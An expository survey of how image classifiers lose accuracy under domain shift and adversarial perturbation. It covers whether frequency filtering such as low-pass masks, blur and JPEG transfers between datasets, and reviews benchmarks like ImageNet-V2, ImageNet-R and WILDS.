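# Image classifiers under domain shift, and whether frequency filtering transfers between datasets

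## Background: distribution shift, image frequencies and filters

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. The list may have two classes, such as benign and malignant, or a thousand kinds of object. Developers train the classifier on a collection of labelled images, then measure its accuracy on other images from the same collection. This measurement is a poor guide to accuracy on images that differ from that collection. A different camera, another hospital, fog, a drawing instead of a photograph, or a small alteration computed to cause errors can reduce accuracy slightly or severely.

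Researchers have proposed frequency filtering as a remedy for both accidental and deliberate changes to images, and it requires little computation. The filter removes an image's fine detail, or less often its coarse shading, before the classifier processes it, in the hope that the removed part hurts classification more than it helps. A setting called the cutoff determines how much is removed, and researchers usually choose it on a single dataset. Testing whether the filter still works on another dataset requires measuring both its accuracy when images change naturally and its protection against attacks, because success at one does not imply success at the other.

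### Kinds of shift

A dataset of images x with labels y is a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of a particular image and label occurring together. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) use the term distribution shift when the training and test distributions differ, that is, when p_train(x, y) ≠ p_test(x, y).

No method could handle every shift that this definition covers. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme example in which the label probabilities of a two-class problem are reversed. Formally, only the distribution has changed, but a classifier that was perfect before is now wrong every time. Researchers therefore group shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes, using its two factorizations, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

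In covariate shift, the distribution of images p(x) changes while the relation p(y|x) between image and label stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested only on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but its pixels look almost nothing like the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also treats changes in contrast and brightness as covariate shift.

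In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while each class looks the same as before. For example, a classifier might be trained on scans from a clinic where one in ten shows a tumour, then used in a screening programme where tumours look the same but appear in only one scan in a thousand.

In concept shift, the images stay the same but the meaning of the labels changes, so p(y|x) changes. Yang and colleagues give the example of two classes merging into one. A filter cannot correct this because it acts only on x. If filtering helps with any natural shift, it is probably covariate shift.

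Authors do not all use these terms the same way. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls a change in p(y) semantic shift and connects it with test images from classes absent from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance* illustrates label shift with a new class, although its formal definition only allows the label distribution to change. New classes are a separate problem because a classifier with a fixed set of labels cannot classify them correctly, with or without filtering.

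Domain shift is a distribution shift in which the classes stay the same but the images come from another source, such as a different camera, place, hospital or style. It is mostly covariate shift, but rarely only that. A second hospital, for example, has a different scanner and different patients, so the class frequencies change as well as the pixels. Sometimes the new source has the same kinds of image in different proportions, such as more night scenes and fewer day scenes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* lists this as sub-population shift, in which the data are a weighted mixture of groups and only the weights change.

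A corruption is an undirected degradation of an image, such as noise, blur or fog. Benchmarks use software to generate corruptions. For instance, CIFAR-10-C applies fifteen corruptions, each at five severities, to the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier err. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example using two classifiers, the machine f₁ and a human annotator f₂. An altered version x* of an image x is adversarial if f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x*), f₂(x) = f₂(x*), and the distance between x and x* in the human's feature space is below a threshold δ. Experimenters cannot measure that distance directly, so they limit the change in pixel values instead.

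The relevant difference here between a corruption and an attack is that an attacker can adapt to a defence. If an engineer puts a filter in front of the network, an attacker who reads about it can compute a new perturbation, whereas a corruption such as fog stays the same.

### Images as sums of waves

The Fourier transform describes an image by fineness of detail, which makes it possible to say what a filter removes. In *Image Processing II*, Nayar (2022) starts with a one-dimensional signal, such as a single row of pixels, and rewrites it as a sum of smooth waves called sinusoids. Each sinusoid has a frequency (how fast it repeats), an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where it starts). Coarse structure can be built from a few slow waves, but sharp edges need many fast ones. For example, eight sinusoids approximate a square wave, which has flat stretches and sudden jumps, fairly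 well, but reproducing its corners exactly takes infinitely many.

In two dimensions the waves become stripes, which may run in any direction. For an image f of N by N pixels, the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), as MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025) writes it for the general rectangular case, is

F[kx, ky] = (1/N²) Σ f[nx, ny] · e^(−2πi(kx·nx + ky·ny)/N)

where the sum runs over all pixels and i is the square root of −1. Each coefficient F[kx, ky] is a complex number, which is only a way of storing an amplitude and a phase together. It measures how strongly the image contains a pattern of stripes that repeats kx times across the picture and ky times down it. With kx = 3 and ky = −4 the stripes run diagonally, three cycles in the width and four in the height. The pair (−3, 4) describes the very same stripes, so the coefficients of an ordinary image come in matching pairs. At kx = ky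 = 0 there are no stripes at all, and the coefficient is the average brightness.

At one extreme, a uniform grey image has a single non-zero coefficient, at zero frequency. At the other, a black image with one bright pixel has coefficients of equal size at every frequency. Computing the transform means transforming each row, then each column of the result. The inverse transform adds up the stripes and returns the original image without loss.

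Spatial frequency can be measured in cycles per image or cycles per pixel. In an image N pixels wide, a pattern with k cycles per image has k/N cycles per pixel. The highest-frequency pattern that pixels can represent alternates light and dark from one pixel to the next, which is half a cycle per pixel, or 16 cycles per image when the image is 32 pixels wide. The unit matters when image sizes differ, because the same number of cycles per image is then a different number of cycles per pixel.

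Photographs have most of their amplitude at low frequencies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found this pattern when they averaged the transforms of the CIFAR-10 validation images. Researchers call a corruption "high-frequency" relative to that average. Gaussian noise, for example, has the same strength at all frequencies but counts as high-frequency because natural images have so little amplitude at high frequencies.

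The discrete cosine transform (DCT) works the same way but uses only cosines, so its coefficients are real numbers. The DFT treats an image as if its right edge were joined to its left, which creates a false jump wherever the two edges differ. The DCT in effect mirrors the image at its edges, which removes the jump. Pattern k fits k half-cycles into the width, so on a strip of eight pixels the patterns run from k = 0, the average, to k = 7, at 7/16 or about 0.44 cycles per pixel. In most photographs, a few low-frequency patterns account for nearly all of the image, which makes the DCT useful for compression.

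### From transform to filter

A low-pass filter transforms the image, multiplies the coefficients by a mask that is one at low frequencies and zero at high ones, and transforms the result back. Yin and colleagues use a square mask. They arrange the coefficients with zero frequency in the middle, keep a centred square of width B, set everything outside it to zero and apply the inverse DFT.

For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the transform has 32 × 32 = 1,024 coefficients per colour channel. A square mask of width B = 15 keeps 15 × 15 = 225 of them, about 22%. It keeps frequencies from −7 to 7 in each direction, so the cutoff, the lowest frequency it removes along a row or column, is 8 cycles per image, or 0.25 cycles per pixel. Along the diagonal, it keeps frequencies up to about 9.9 cycles per image. A circular mask would have the same cutoff in every direction, so two papers that report the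 same width but use differently shaped masks have used slightly different filters.

The 22% is a share of the coefficients, not of the image's content. Most of the content of natural images is at low frequencies, so the reconstructed image looks blurred but is usually recognisable.

A high-pass filter keeps the fast patterns and removes the slow ones. Yin and colleagues define theirs with a square centred on the highest frequency, which makes the widths awkward to compare. Their high-pass filter of width 31 on CIFAR-10 keeps 961 of the 1,024 coefficients, but the 63 it removes include the average brightness and the slowest shading.

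Gaussian blur reaches a similar result without an explicit transform. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, where the weights follow a bell curve of standard deviation σ. Sliding a weighted average over an image is a convolution, and Nayar shows that convolution in pixels equals multiplication in frequencies. The transform of a bell curve is another bell curve, so blurring multiplies the frequency coefficients by a mask with a soft edge. A wider blur gives a narrower mask. With σ = 1 pixel, the mask halves the amplitude at about 0.19 cycles per pixel, leaves about 29% of it at 0.25 and under 1% at the limit of 0.5. Because a blur has no sharp cutoff, any quoted cutoff needs a stated convention, such as the half-amplitude point. The soft edge avoids the faint ripples that a hard mask leaves beside strong edges in the filtered image.

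JPEG compression is a low-pass filter in an even looser sense. The encoder separates brightness from colour, usually stores the colour at reduced resolution, cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and computes the DCT of each block. It then divides every coefficient by a number from a table and rounds to the nearest integer. The divisors are larger for fine patterns. At quality 50, the standard brightness table has 16 for the block average and 99 for the finest diagonal pattern. A coefficient of 40 at that finest frequency rounds to zero, while a coefficient of 200 is approximately preserved. JPEG therefore removes weak high frequencies and keeps strong ones, so what it removes depends on the image. It can also add fine detail, such as visible seams between blocks. Researchers who proposed JPEG as a defence assumed that it removes high-frequency content, which is only approximately true.

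There are two ways to use any of these filters. One can add the filter only at test time, to a network trained on unfiltered images. This causes a covariate shift of its own, because the network was not trained on such blurred images. Or one can apply the filter during training as well, so that the network adapts to what remains. Yin and colleagues did this with the width-15 filter on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on unattacked, uncorrupted images fell from 96.3% to 92.4%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they used a width of 45, and accuracy fell from 76.2% to 70.8%.

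In their corruption tests, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 72.7% on images with Gaussian blur, against 89.3% for the network trained with the low-pass filter. Gaussian blur and a square mask are different operations, so this gap does not measure the cost of test-time filtering exactly, but it suggests that much of the loss at test time comes from the network's unfamiliarity with filtered images rather than from missing information. The two uses of the filter also differ in what is transferred to a new dataset. The cutoff may be the only thing carried over with a test-time filter. If the network was trained on filtered images, the experimenter must say whether that network moves to the target dataset too, or whether a new one is trained on target images passed through the old filter.

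### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the classifier labels correctly. These images can still be difficult, such as foggy photographs from a new city. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under a specified attack of specified strength.

The strength of an adversarial attack is its perturbation budget, usually written ε. The most common rule allows each pixel value to change by at most ε. For CIFAR-10, ε is often 8/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 3% of the range. Another rule limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Robust accuracies measured under different rules or budgets are not comparable.

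Projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack are two standard attacks. PGD repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, moving the image back inside the budget after each step. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Both give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed on images that survive these.

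PGD is also used for defence, in adversarial training, where the developer trains the network on attacked images. Yang and colleagues describe this as two competing optimisations. The inner one finds the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer one adjusts the network until it classifies the perturbed image correctly. A filter needs far less computation, which is much of its appeal.

Whether a filter protects a classifier depends on what the attacker knows. Yin and colleagues ran PGD against an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and found that the perturbations spread about evenly across frequencies. If the attacker ignores the filter, the width-15 mask would delete some 78% of the energy of such a perturbation and shrink its length to about 47%. An adaptive attack, which is computed with knowledge of the defence, can avoid this loss. The mask is a linear operation, so the attacker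 can compute gradients through the filter and network together as easily as through the network alone. Those gradients contain only frequencies that the filter lets pass, so under a limit on length the attacker can put the entire perturbation into the 225 surviving coefficients. JPEG is a little harder to attack this way because rounding has no useful gradient, but an attacker can substitute a smooth approximation.

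Yin and colleagues conclude that no method based on removing high frequencies should be expected to withstand worst-case perturbations, because noise at almost any frequency, except perhaps the very lowest, misled the ordinary network. They infer this from responses to noise rather than from an attack restricted to low frequencies, but the reasoning is hard to fault for a network without other protection. Robust accuracy against an attacker who did not know about the filter is therefore a much weaker property than security.

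### What a test of transfer has to report

A filter transfers if its benefit on the source dataset carries over to a target dataset with its settings unchanged. Showing this requires measuring both clean and robust accuracy on each dataset, with and without the filter.

| Measurement | Without the filter | With the filter, same cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Source, clean | Starting point | Price of the filter on familiar data |
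| Source, attacked | Protection the network has by itself | Protection the filter adds |
| Target, clean | Loss due to the shift | Whether the filter reduces or deepens that loss |
| Target, attacked | Protection left after the shift | Whether the added protection carries over |

Without results for the unfiltered classifier, a good result on the target may simply mean that the target is easy. The experiment also needs source results to show that the filter had a benefit that could transfer. The experimenter has to use an adaptive attack and compute it afresh on the target images, with the same budget.

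Experimenters must fix the cutoff before seeing results on the target dataset. If they try ten cutoffs there and report the best, they have shown only that some filter works on the target, which is easier than showing that a filter transfers. If image sizes differ, they should also report whether they kept the cutoff constant in cycles per image or in cycles per pixel.

A filter can pass part of this test and fail the rest because the rows depend on different things. Clean accuracy depends on which frequencies distinguish the classes. If the source dataset contains vehicles, which differ in outline, and the target contains woven fabrics, which differ in grain, a cutoff that barely affects accuracy on the vehicles could erase the details that distinguish the fabrics. This could happen even though the filter removes the same share of an evenly spread perturbation from both datasets. Robust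 accuracy on the fabrics would also fall, because an image misclassified before any attack cannot count as robust.

The opposite failure is just as possible. If coarse shapes separate the target dataset's classes, the filter leaves clean accuracy intact, but the network then relies on the frequencies that the filter passes, which an adaptive attacker can still perturb. The smallest perturbation that succeeds there depends on the target dataset and its network, and cannot be determined from the cutoff.

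The effect of filtering can also vary under natural shift. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, training with the width-15 filter raised average accuracy across the fifteen corruptions of CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 83.0%. But it lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% under reduced contrast, because both corruptions act mainly on the low frequencies that the filter keeps. A cutoff chosen for its average accuracy can therefore make a system less accurate in foggy conditions.

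## Accuracy measured on newly collected and shifted images

Researchers measure how much accuracy existing classifiers lose under a shift by testing them on images collected later or elsewhere, or made in a different style. Testing the classifiers without altering them gives a good estimate of the loss but little information about its cause.

### Two rebuilt test sets

A mild shift arises when someone repeats the procedure that produced a dataset to collect new images of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two graduate students labelled them following the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Paid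 workers picked out the photographs that showed a given class, and the team sampled 10,000 of them to form the test set known as ImageNet-V2.

The team then tested over 30 classifiers on the new CIFAR-10 images and about 65 on ImageNet-V2, ranging from methods that predate deep learning to the best networks of 2018. All of them lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of CIFAR-10 alone, had found drops of 4 to 10 points.

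To narrow down the explanation, the 2019 paper splits the change in error rate into three terms:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here L_S and L_S′ are the error rates on the old and new test sets, and L_D and L_D′ are the error rates that unlimited images from the old and new distributions would give. The last term is sampling error, which for 10,000 images is at most about one point either way (at 95% confidence), too little to explain a drop of eleven. The first term covers overfitting to the old test set, which developers had used to choose between models for almost ten years. The newest models gained most on the new images, whereas they should have gained least if overfitting were the main reason for the drop. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one, and each extra point on ImageNet with about 1.1. Recht and colleagues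 concede that overfitting could still have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, but they mainly suspect the middle term, a difference between the two distributions.

For every candidate photograph, the ImageNet-V2 team recorded the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. This share averages 0.71 for the original ImageNet images and 0.73 for ImageNet-V2, yet average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on ImageNet-V2. When the team built a test set from the same pool using only photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, the drop shrank to 3.2 points. With the ten most-picked photographs in each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images. The team had checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels. The choice of sampling rule therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the worst and best convolutional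 networks since AlexNet.

The 11.8-point drop is open to dispute. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a later analysis that found a statistical bias in how ImageNet-V2 was built and put the drop at 3.6 points after correcting for it.

### From source accuracy to target accuracy

The old accuracy predicted the new one closely, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. For ImageNet the fitted line is

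new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in per cent. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested this relation much more widely, with 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They fitted the line to 78 ordinary models, on a logit scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Source accuracy explained practically all of the variation between models on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes.

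Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line might appear. Suppose every image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every classifier has a skill s. The classifier labels an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy on the whole test set is then

α = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

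If image difficulty has a different mean and spread in a second test set, Φ⁻¹ of the second accuracy is a linear function of Φ⁻¹ of the first. For example, if σ is 1 on both sets and the mean difficulty rises by 0.5, a classifier with 80% accuracy falls to about 69%, while one with 95% falls only to about 90%. The better classifier loses less accuracy, as in the measurements, although neither has any special resistance to the shift. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation.

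The line changes what counts as evidence of robustness. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but mostly because it was more accurate to begin with. They therefore define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the model's source and target accuracy, and β(acc₁) is the target accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with that source accuracy. An ordinary model has ρ near zero.

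A recent example uses CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class name and choosing the closest. It can do this without training on ImageNet, which researchers call zero-shot classification. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mid-sized version, ViT-B/16, scores 66.72% on ImageNet and 60.86% on ImageNet-V2. Recht's line predicts 1.11 × 66.72 − 20.2 = 53.9% on ImageNet-V2, so effective robustness is about 7 points. This estimate is approximate because the line comes from older models and uses plain percentages. ImageNet is also not CLIP's training data, so the "source" accuracy in the formula is itself accuracy on a new dataset, which makes the comparison with ImageNet-trained networks less direct.

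Effective robustness can also have no practical benefit. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks on video, scoring each clip by the worst result among its nearly identical frames. On one of the two video sets, these networks had 6.7 points of effective robustness on average, yet among the ResNet-50 models they were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without adversarial training. Their source accuracy had fallen so far that the line predicted very low accuracy on the shifted frames. For this reason the paper also reports relative robustness, the difference in target accuracy with and without the intervention.

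A filtered network can also have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate than an unfiltered one. Yin and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracies of 76.2% without their low-pass filter and 70.8% with it. By Recht's line, ordinary networks with those accuracies should score about 64.4% and 58.4% on ImageNet-V2. A filtered network that scored 61% there would have positive effective robustness, but its user would still be better off without the filter, because the unfiltered network should score about 64.4%.

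### Where the line bends or breaks

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations between source and target accuracy on datasets besides ImageNet, including satellite images and wildlife camera photographs. The correlations held across architectures, training set sizes and training durations. They were weaker for some synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals.

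Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no real information about the class, can make source and target accuracy negatively correlated. A developer who picked the model with the best source accuracy would then tend to get lower target accuracy. They also proved a lower bound on the target error of a linear classifier under such conditions.

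The way a test set is built can also distort the linear relation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted images. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than this ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. For more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet corresponds to at least eight on ImageNet-A. Much of the dataset's apparent difficulty is thus specific to the network used to select its images.

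Figures compiled by Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) in *ODP-Bench* show that the main test sets for natural shift differ in size and in the kind of shift they test. The last three in the table belong to WILDS, a collection of datasets whose shifts come from real applications.

| Test set | What differs from the training images | Classes | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, same procedure | 1,000 | 3 sets of 10,000 |
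| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes and views | 313, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet | 18,574 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 200 | 7,500 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions | 200 | 30,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | 1,000 | 50,889 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras in other places | 182 | 42,791 |
| FMoW | Satellite images of other years and regions | 62 | 22,108 |
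| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from another hospital | 2 | 85,054 |

### Methods that help with one shift and fail on another

Taori and colleagues concluded that the robustness methods available in 2020 did little for natural shifts. Training on far more data was the main exception, but it added only 2.1 points of effective robustness for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. One network trained on 300 million images scored −0.23. Robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (r = 0.24).

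Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the general conclusion, using test sets they had built. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the images in ImageNet-R, compared with 7.9% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same 200 classes. When they also trained the network on images distorted with both AugMix and DeepAugment, which vary texture and other local properties, its error on ImageNet-R fell to 53.2%. Every method that improved accuracy on corrupted images also improved it on a collection of naturally blurry photographs.

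The two groups disagree less than it seems. Taori and colleagues also found substantial effective robustness, 11.2 points, when they tested the same combination of methods on ImageNet-R. Much of the dispute is about which shift is typical. Photographs in ImageNet-V2 have ordinary textures, so making a network less dependent on texture helps little there. It can help more on ImageNet-R, which includes images such as embroidered dogs, whose texture is nothing like a real dog's.

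These methods did little to reduce error under geographic change. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from Google StreetView pictures of storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, all taken in 2019 with a new camera system, then tested them with one condition changed at a time. The ordinary network's error was 27.2% under the training conditions, 28.6% with the old camera, and 27.7% and 28.3% on pictures from 2017 and 2018. On French storefronts it was 56.7%, which AugMix reduced only to 55.4% and DeepAugment raised to 59.1%. On a fourth test set, of clothing photographs with changed size, viewpoint, zoom and occlusion, no method gave a substantial gain beyond what better source accuracy explained.

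No method tested, including larger networks and pretraining, helped on every kind of shift. The storefront images are a discouraging case for filtering because French shops differ from American ones in architecture and design, and removing fine detail does not remove those differences. Filtering is more likely to help where the shift changes texture or noise. However, the gain on ImageNet-R came from varied training images, so it does not show that deleting frequencies would also help.

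Accuracy depends on the strength of a shift as well as its kind. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise to handwritten digits in ten steps. They trained networks on the clean digits and the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve generalisation to new domains. For each method, they averaged the accuracy of the three models that did best at the fourth step. At that step, ResNet-50 networks averaged 97.4% with ordinary training and 97.8% with a method called spectral decoupling. At the sixth step, the averages were 54.8% and 76.5%, although accuracy varied widely among the ordinarily trained networks.

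The ranking of methods can also reverse as the shift grows stronger. Among small networks, CAD reached 94.1% accuracy to Mixup's 93.2% at the fourth step, but 58.6% to Mixup's 69.2% at the sixth. Training on a strong shift also does not always protect against a mild one. It did for noise, but networks trained on strongly rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated ones than networks trained without rotated digits. When Li and colleagues darkened CIFAR-10 images and added the noise of low-light photography, training on the most extreme images reduced accuracy even on clean pictures. Testing a filter at one strength of shift therefore does not show that its advantage holds at others.

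### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Huang and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP and more than 20 methods that adapt it without labels during use. Two of these methods, TPS and OnZeta, achieved the best score on every dataset in the table below. TPS slightly shifts the text representation of each class, and OnZeta estimates how common each class is among the incoming images.

| CLIP ViT-B/16, accuracy in % | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
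|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.7 | 60.9 | 47.9 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
| TPS | 70.3 | 64.0 | 58.4 | 79.3 | 50.3 |
| OnZeta | 71.1 | 63.3 | 48.6 | 75.5 | 52.1 |

CLIP scores higher on the renditions in ImageNet-R than on the ordinary photographs in ImageNet, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because ImageNet-R has 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, and choosing among fewer classes is easier. On ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, which have all 1,000 classes, unadapted CLIP's accuracy is about 6 and 21 points lower than on ImageNet.

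The adaptation methods raise CLIP's accuracy but don't make it more robust in Taori's sense, at least on ImageNet-V2. Measured against Recht's line, effective robustness falls from 7.0 points without adaptation to 6.2 with TPS and 4.6 with OnZeta. OnZeta has the highest ImageNet accuracy but is barely more accurate than plain CLIP on ImageNet-A. Huang and colleagues likewise conclude that the best kind of adaptation depends on the shift.

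Pathology images routinely differ between hospitals because each hospital has its own scanners and staining procedure. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained networks on Camelyon17 images from three hospitals and tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data. The accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 95.2% to 78.3%. On FMoW satellite images, their accuracy was 51.1% on familiar data and 27.5% in the region of the shifted data where they did worst.

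As a remedy, the paper replaces the usual classifier, which learns p(y|x), with a generative one, which learns p(x|y), the distribution of images within each class. To classify an image, the program adds noise to it, then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to restore it once for each class. It picks the class with the smallest restoration error. The idea is that a model of the whole image cannot rely on a single cue, such as the colour of a hospital's stain. This classifier scored 98.3% on the familiar hospitals and 90.8% on the new one. On FMoW, the corresponding scores were 62.8% and 35.8%.

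Part of this gain reflects generally higher accuracy, since on FMoW the generative classifiers lie higher up the same line as the others. They lie above the line on a dataset of faces, a dataset of text comments and possibly Camelyon17, where the results are noisy. For now, they also require too much computation to be practical, because the diffusion model must process the image several times for every class.

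Classifiers can fail on images from a new scanner, and a single accuracy figure does not explain why. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) trained classifiers to recognise dividing cells in breast cancer tissue, using images from two scanners, and tested them on images from a third. They measured F1, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct. Four large models pretrained on pathology images scored between 0.767 and 0.814, and a small ResNet-18 trained only on expert labels scored 0.711.

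Gao and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks to imitate the large models. The imitators became better at ranking cells from least to most suspicious, but their F1 barely changed, largely because of the decision threshold, the score above which a cell counts as dividing. The team had chosen it on the two training scanners. On one new scanner, an imitator labelled 21% of cells as dividing when the true share was 35%. Adding one constant to every score raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.762, matching the result from a threshold chosen with the new scanner's own labels. The threshold closely resembles a fixed frequency cutoff, since it was tuned on the source data and was wrong for the target, even though the network still ranked the cells well.

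In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) tested a change of architecture on external data. Their network is equivariant to quarter turns, so rotating the image by 90 degrees rearranges its internal features in a predictable way. They compared it with ConvNeXt, the ordinary network it was based on. When trained from scratch on a source dataset, the equivariant network led by 15.26 points in a test that moved from a collection of pet photographs to one of dogs, by 2.25 on Camelyon17, where it was ahead on nine of ten slides, and by 1.49 on a second collection of scenes. With pretraining on ImageNet, ConvNeXt led instead, by 4.45 points on ImageNet-V2.

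These differences show which network is more accurate on the new images, but not how much accuracy either one lost. They look similar to the differences on the source validation images, which were 15.2 points for pets, 1.8 for tissue and 2.7 for scenes, so most of the advantage on shifted images is what one would expect from a network that was already more accurate on the source images. That advantage is useful to someone choosing a network, but it is weak evidence that equivariance specifically protects against shift.

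### Whether pretrained models have seen the test

A model pretrained on a large collection may score well on a shifted test set only because the collection included similar images. If CLIP's 400 million training images include sketches, toys and paintings, then ImageNet-R does not represent a shift for CLIP. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this point about networks pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures. This pretraining cut one large network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram contains many artistic renditions, which ImageNet's collectors had excluded. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has ten times as many labelled images as the standard set, reduced a ResNet-50's error only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

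The stronger version of the objection is that the test images themselves are in the training data, so the score partly reflects memorization. This can happen even with small datasets. Hölzl and colleagues had to remove 501 exact duplicates shared by their two pet collections, and a search for identical files would miss cropped or recompressed copies. The weaker version is only that the training data contain images of the same kind.

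Defenders of CLIP can reply that training-set size and overlap do not fully explain its robustness. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) surveyed more than 200 models in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* and found that a large CLIP model kept 93.8% of its ImageNet accuracy under natural shifts, while a ResNet-34 with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy kept 42.3%. Several networks trained on 300 million to a billion images without captions kept between 66% and 81%. Those images also came from the internet and probably included renditions, so exposure to renditions alone does not explain CLIP's lead over these networks. Li and colleagues, in their study of degrees of shift, cite a later finding that the diversity of the training data is the main source of CLIP's robustness.

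This answers the charge of memorisation better than it answers the weaker objection, because saying that diversity makes CLIP robust is close to saying that little is unfamiliar to it. Li and colleagues' own results fit that reading. They trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features for clean handwritten digits, then added the mildest noise in their series. CLIP's accuracy dropped by over 40 points more than that of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the same digits. Li and colleagues suspect that such noise is very rare in CLIP's training data. They consider rotation a more familiar change, and on rotated digits CLIP was only slightly worse than the ResNet-50 under small rotations and much better under large ones.

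Sketches in the pretraining data can distort a test of whether a filter transfers between datasets, though this isn't a problem for someone who only wants accurate labels on sketches. An experimenter may choose the filter's cutoff on ImageNet, but if the network was pretrained on images from across the web, the filter could seem to transfer well to ImageNet-Sketch because the network had already been trained on sketches.

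### What the drops leave unexplained

Images in a new dataset differ from the original ones in many ways at once. Recht and colleagues could nearly eliminate the accuracy drop on ImageNet by choosing photographs that more workers recognised, but they could not explain why the others were harder. The possible causes they suggested included object size, unusual poses and photographic effects. The storefront experiment changed only one recorded condition, the country, but French and American streets also differ in lettering, colours, building materials and much else. Frequency content may change along with any of these properties without causing the errors.

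Keeping the scene fixed gives a tighter comparison. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, evaluated 44 classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images and on photographs of those images after they were displayed on a screen or printed on paper. Only the capture changed, so differences in subject or composition cannot explain the errors. Pairing also shows changes in individual predictions that the average hides. A five-point drop in accuracy may mean that five images in a hundred became misclassified, or that fifteen did while ten others became correct.

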